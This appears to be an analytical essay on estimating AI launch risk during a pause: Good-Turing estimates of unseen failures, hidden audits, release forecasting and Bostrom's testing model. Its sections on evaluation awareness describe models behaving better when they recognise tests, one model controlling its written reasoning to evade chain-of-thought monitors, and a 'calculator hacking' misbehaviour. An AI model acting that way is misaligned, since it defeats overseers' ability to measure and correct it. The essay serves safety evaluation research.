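These calculations assume that audit failures fall at the same rate as launch risk. A launch happens once and either causes a catastrophe or does not, so researchers cannot measure its risk directly and have to rely on substitutes.

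A simple substitute is the number of new kinds of failure that testers find per thousand sessions. If they find thirty in the first thousand sessions and three in the tenth thousand, they are running out of failures that this kind of testing can reveal. Testers can also use the Good-Turing method to estimate how likely the next session is to reveal a new kind of failure.

Suppose testers run 1,000 sessions and 940 go well. In the other 60, one kind of failure appears 25 times, another 17 times and a third 10 times, while eight kinds appear once each. The method estimates the chance that the next session will show a new kind of failure by dividing the number of kinds that appeared exactly once by the number of sessions, which gives about 8/1,000, or 0.8%.

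To see why this works, let q be the chance that a particular kind of failure appears in a session. Over n sessions, the expected number of kinds that appear exactly once, divided by n, is

Σ q · (1 − q)^(n−1),

where the sum runs over all the kinds. The expected chance that the next session shows a kind that has not yet appeared is

Σ q · (1 − q)^n.

The two differ only by a factor of 1 − q in each term, which is very close to 1 for rare failures. Alan Turing developed the method while working on the Enigma code, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing gave Good a simple justification, but Good forgot the details.

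Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies the method to software testing by treating each new program behaviour as a new species. The estimate is useful even if testers have found no errors. The first error would be something new, so the chance of discovering something new is an upper bound on the chance that the next test exposes an error, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains. Researchers in a pause could be in this position if they had seen many odd behaviours but no dangerous ones.

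The estimate can be imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a general guarantee for N sessions, which at 95% confidence puts the error below

1/N + 2.42 · √(ln 80 / N).

For 1,000 sessions, the guaranteed error bound is about 16 percentage points, which is far too wide to be useful when the estimate is 0.8%. Reducing the bound to one point takes about 257,000 sessions. The actual error will often be much smaller, because the bound covers the worst case.

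A 95% bound for one chosen date can be wrong on other dates, and a developer who checks the estimate every week and stops at the first reassuring result is likely to pick one of those. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derive a bound that stays valid however often the developer checks.

They explain it with an imaginary gambler, who might bet before each session that the chance of a new kind of failure is below 10%. The gambler wins a little when nothing new appears and loses more when something does. If the true chance stays at or above 10%, the odds do not favour the gambler, and the chance of the starting money ever growing twentyfold is at most 5%. If the money does grow twentyfold, the developer can be 95% confident that the chance of a new kind of failure has fallen below 10%.

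Li and colleagues tested the method on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents. An AI judge identified failures, which the researchers grouped into 538 kinds. The true chance that the next session would show a new kind of failure started at around 15% and fell below 10%. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to confirm that the chance was below 10%, a level still far too high for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

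Checking every session by hand would also be slow. Li and colleagues used an AI judge to label most sessions and checked a sample against correct labels. They needed 8,943 sessions but only 896 correct labels. That could be a good trade during a pause, when computing power may be easier to get than experts' time.

The estimate can fall without the system becoming safer, because it falls as soon as testers have seen a failure, even if nobody has fixed it. Li and colleagues suggest developers can avoid this by counting a failure as new whenever their existing fixes would not prevent it. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh's *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) also counts situations that testers have seen, but too few times to judge reliably.

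The estimate also doesn't measure how bad the unseen failures are. Li and colleagues note that no method based on sampling can put an upper bound on the expected harm if an extremely rare event could cause unlimited damage. Suppose a system will run a billion sessions in its first year after launch, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 63%. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk per session is no higher than one in a billion would take about three billion test sessions without a catastrophe, or about eight years at a million sessions a day. Researchers therefore have to rely on precursors and on assumptions about how they relate to catastrophes.

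### Hidden audits and forecasts

Developers fix the failures they find in testing, so their scores on those tests can improve faster than the system does. A separate team could keep some tests hidden and give the developers only the overall results. To keep the monthly results comparable, the team would need to write new scenarios of equal difficulty each month. If failures fell by 60% on the developers' own tests and by 20% on the hidden ones, the 20% would be the better guide to how fast the system is improving.

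Researchers can also make forecasts and check them later. Some methods in the Good-Turing family predict how many new items a larger sample would contain. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses them to estimate how much a language model knows but has not yet expressed. Testers could use the same approach to predict how many new kinds of failure they will find next month.

OpenAI has tried to forecast a model's misbehaviour before releasing it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write a replacement. They counted how often the new replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared these rates with the rates after release. The study covered four models in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations.

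When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times as common or as rare, the method usually predicted the direction correctly. On the kinds of misbehaviour covered by both the method and a standard set of difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts. It was much less reliable about exact rates. Its forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate, but one was too low by a factor of about 21. Williams and colleagues predicted that a behaviour they call "calculator hacking" would appear in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, but it appeared in 35.2.

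Errors this large could hide the difference between the two schedules, which differ by a factor of only 2.5 after 1.3 years. But an error that stays the same each month would not hide it. If every forecast is five times too low, the line on a logarithmic plot sits lower but keeps its shape. A consistent measure is therefore better for judging the shape of progress than one that is more accurate on average but whose error varies from month to month. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved, so developers should keep the simulation the same throughout a pause.

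A paused system has no general users, so researchers can't check their forecasts against users' conversations. They could instead check them against the results of the next hidden audit or against limited use inside the company, although neither would fully match conditions after launch.

### Visible failures get fixed first

The most serious bias arises because people fix frequent failures first, as in software testing. The measured failure rate therefore falls quickly and then flattens, even if launch risk follows a different curve.

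Suppose obvious failures appear in 10% of test sessions at the start of the pause and subtle ones in 2%. Every three months, researchers remove 90% of the remaining obvious failures and 20% of the remaining subtle ones. Suppose also that only the subtle failures could lead to a catastrophe, so launch risk falls in proportion to them.

| Months into the pause | Measured failure rate | Fall since the previous row | Launch risk | Fall since the previous row |
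|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0% | | 20.0% | |
| 3 | 2.6% | 78% | 16.0% | 20% |
| 6 | 1.4% | 47% | 12.8% | 20% |
| 9 | 1.0% | 25% | 10.2% | 20% |

The measured rate falls much faster at the start, while launch risk falls steadily. If the catastrophic failures never appeared in tests, the measured rate could follow the same path while launch risk stayed at 20%. Researchers can reduce this bias by tracking obvious and subtle failures separately, but only for failures that their tests can detect.

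An AI judge's mistakes can also make the line flatten. Suppose real failures halve every three months, from 8% of sessions to 4%, 2% and 1%, while the judge wrongly flags another 1% of sessions throughout. The measured rate falls from 9% to 5%, 3% and 2%, which are drops of 44%, 40% and 33%, so steady progress looks front-loaded.

### Systems that recognise tests

A capable AI system may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues report in *EvalDetectBench* (2026) that leading language models can often recognise evaluations. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could partly distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of six models. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model's outputs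 too often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test.

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which compliance differed by more than 1% between conditions for only five of 25 models, and another in which a model's remarks about being in a test had little connection with its behaviour. Some evaluations can therefore still be useful when models recognise them, but developers cannot assume that a dangerous system would behave like the average model in these studies.

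A system's ability to recognise tests can change during a pause, and this can distort the apparent shape of progress. Suppose a system misbehaves in 10% of real sessions but never in tests that it recognises. If it recognises 20% of the tests at first, the measured rate is 8%. If training raises that share to 80% over the next three months, the measured rate falls to 2%. If the share then stays at 80%, the measured rate stops falling. The plot would show rapid progress followed by a slowdown, although the system had not become any safer.

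More realistic tests help. Williams and colleagues found that models showed about as much awareness of being tested in simulated conversations as in real use, and much less than in traditional evaluations. But long tasks with many tools are harder to simulate, and a pause would have to cover them.

Developers can also monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, but this may become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also reports that Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

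A halving in flags could therefore overstate the improvement. Suppose monitors caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's. If they flagged 90 cases for Sol and 45 for Astra, Sol would have misbehaved 100 times and Astra 75 times. Misbehaviour would have fallen by 25%, while flags fell by 50%.

OpenAI says its evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests in which it told the model to do so, and that in other tests Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. But *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the company's system card as reporting a decrease in monitorability on its standard tests too, and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the description "substantial decrease". The fall in flags is probably partly real, but nobody can say how much without knowing how the monitors' catch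 rate changed. Researchers could estimate that rate by planting known misbehaviour among the tasks and counting how much the monitors catch.

### When the effort or the system changes

A plot of risk against time can also flatten because effort stops growing, for example when a developer has no computing power left for more AI labour. Researchers should therefore also plot risk against total hours of work. If only the time plot flattens, more staff or computing power might restore the earlier pace. If both flatten, the remaining problems are probably harder.

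Researchers will also retrain the system during the pause and may gradually raise its capabilities. Their tests will probably improve too, so the measured failure rate could rise while the system gets safer. To separate these effects, researchers can save a copy of the system every few months and run each new test on all the copies. Suppose a new test in month six finds failures in 30% of sessions with the first copy, 20% with the month-three copy and 16% with the current one. By that measure, risk fell 33% in the first three months and 20% in the next three. Better tests can't explain the difference, because researchers ran the same test on all three copies.

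If a company replaces the system, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its test results no longer form a single trend unless it also tests the old system again. To tell whether progress is slowing, a developer would have to keep each successor's results separate.

### Bostrom's testing model

Bostrom's main models assume the developer knows the launch risk. In a later model, the developer must learn it from tests. At the start of the pause, the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, for an average of 50%. It then falls on the same front-loaded schedule in every case.

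The developer runs a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%. The system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 40% launch risk has a 40% chance of failing. Let πᵢ be the developer's probability that the system started at level i, and rᵢ the risk at the time of the test for a system that started there. Bayes' rule multiplies πᵢ by 1 − rᵢ after a pass and by rᵢ after a fail, then rescales the results to add up to one.

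The first test comes after about 2.2 months, when the risk has fallen to 80% of its initial level.

| Initial risk | Risk at the first test | Probability of this level before the test | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 14% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 4% | 14% | 23% | 1% |
| 20% | 16% | 14% | 20% | 6% |
| 50% | 40% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 80% | 64% | 14% | 9% | 23% |
| 95% | 76% | 14% | 6% | 27% |
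| 99% | 79% | 14% | 5% | 28% |

Before the test, the developer's expected risk is 40%. A pass lowers it to 24% and a fail raises it to 64%. Even after a pass, there is a 19% chance that the system started at 80% risk or higher.

A pass would be less reassuring if the system could tell when it was being tested. Suppose it recognised half of the tests it would otherwise have failed, and passed them. A pass should then lower the expected risk only to 34%, but a developer who did not know about this would still believe the risk was 24%.

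The tests soon become rare because progress slows. The second comes after about 7 months, the third after 1.7 years, the fourth after 6.1 years and the fifth after almost 17 years. So only two tests have taken place by 1.3 years, and four by 6.3 years. If progress stayed at 70% a year, there would be a test every 2.2 months.

The model cannot show whether progress is front-loaded, because the developer in it already knows how quickly risk will fall and is unsure only about the starting level. In a real pause, the developer would have to learn both. Bostrom's timing of the tests also requires knowing when the risk has fallen by 20%, which nobody could observe directly.

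### Why responding to evidence beats a fixed date

A developer who can respond to test results can also ignore them and keep to a fixed date. Being able to respond therefore gives an expected outcome at least as good as fixing the date in advance, and a better one if some result would change the decision, provided the developer interprets the results correctly and the tests do not take too much time or money.

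For example, the system has a 49% chance of passing both of the first two tests. If it does, the expected risk after 1.3 years is 11%, and under the basic stopping rule the developer should launch. The system has a 21% chance of failing both. The expected risk after 1.3 years is then 46%, and under the same rule the developer should wait until 6.3 years, even if there are no more tests. Compared with launching at 1.3 years, waiting raises expected remaining life from about 734 years to 777. A developer with a fixed launch date of 1.3 years would have launched in both cases.

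Bostrom calculates the best policy for each of his eight scenarios, using his fuller model of how people value the years. In scenario 1, where the pause starts today, the developer waits an average of 1.4 years to launch a system that starts at 1% risk and 8.9 years to launch one that starts at 99%. The developer would launch the 1% system immediately if they knew how safe it was.

Testing can lengthen or shorten the pause. In scenario 1, it raises the average wait from 3.9 to about 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In scenario 2, where progress after the first 1.3 years is faster, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing lengthens the wait in four of the eight scenarios and shortens it in the other four, but it raises expected utility in all eight, by 0.06% to 3.58%. Bostrom attributes these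 small gains partly to the tests being infrequent and not very sensitive.

(The waits without tests are surprisingly long. A developer who learns nothing can treat the seven possible levels as a single risk of 50%, for which Bostrom's earlier table gives waits of 1.3 and 4.1 years in these two scenarios, instead of 3.9 and 6.3. He may have used somewhat different settings.)

The gains depend on decision-makers being free to act on the results. If a front-runner has a lead of only a few months, a competitor might catch up before the second test. A government might also have promised to end the pause on a certain date. In either case, a bad result could not delay the launch, though it might still help researchers choose what to fix.

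Decision-makers also have to count every result. A system with a 64% launch risk has a 36% chance of passing one of Bostrom's tests, but a 74% chance of passing at least one of three. A developer who kept repeating the test until the system passed would learn very little from the pass. Deciding in advance how many tests to run, and which results would extend the pause, makes it harder to explain away a failure.

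They could also write down, before seeing any results, what they would expect the hidden audits to show if progress were steady and if it were front-loaded. They could then schedule a review for the end of the first year, when a slowdown as sharp as Bostrom's should be visible.
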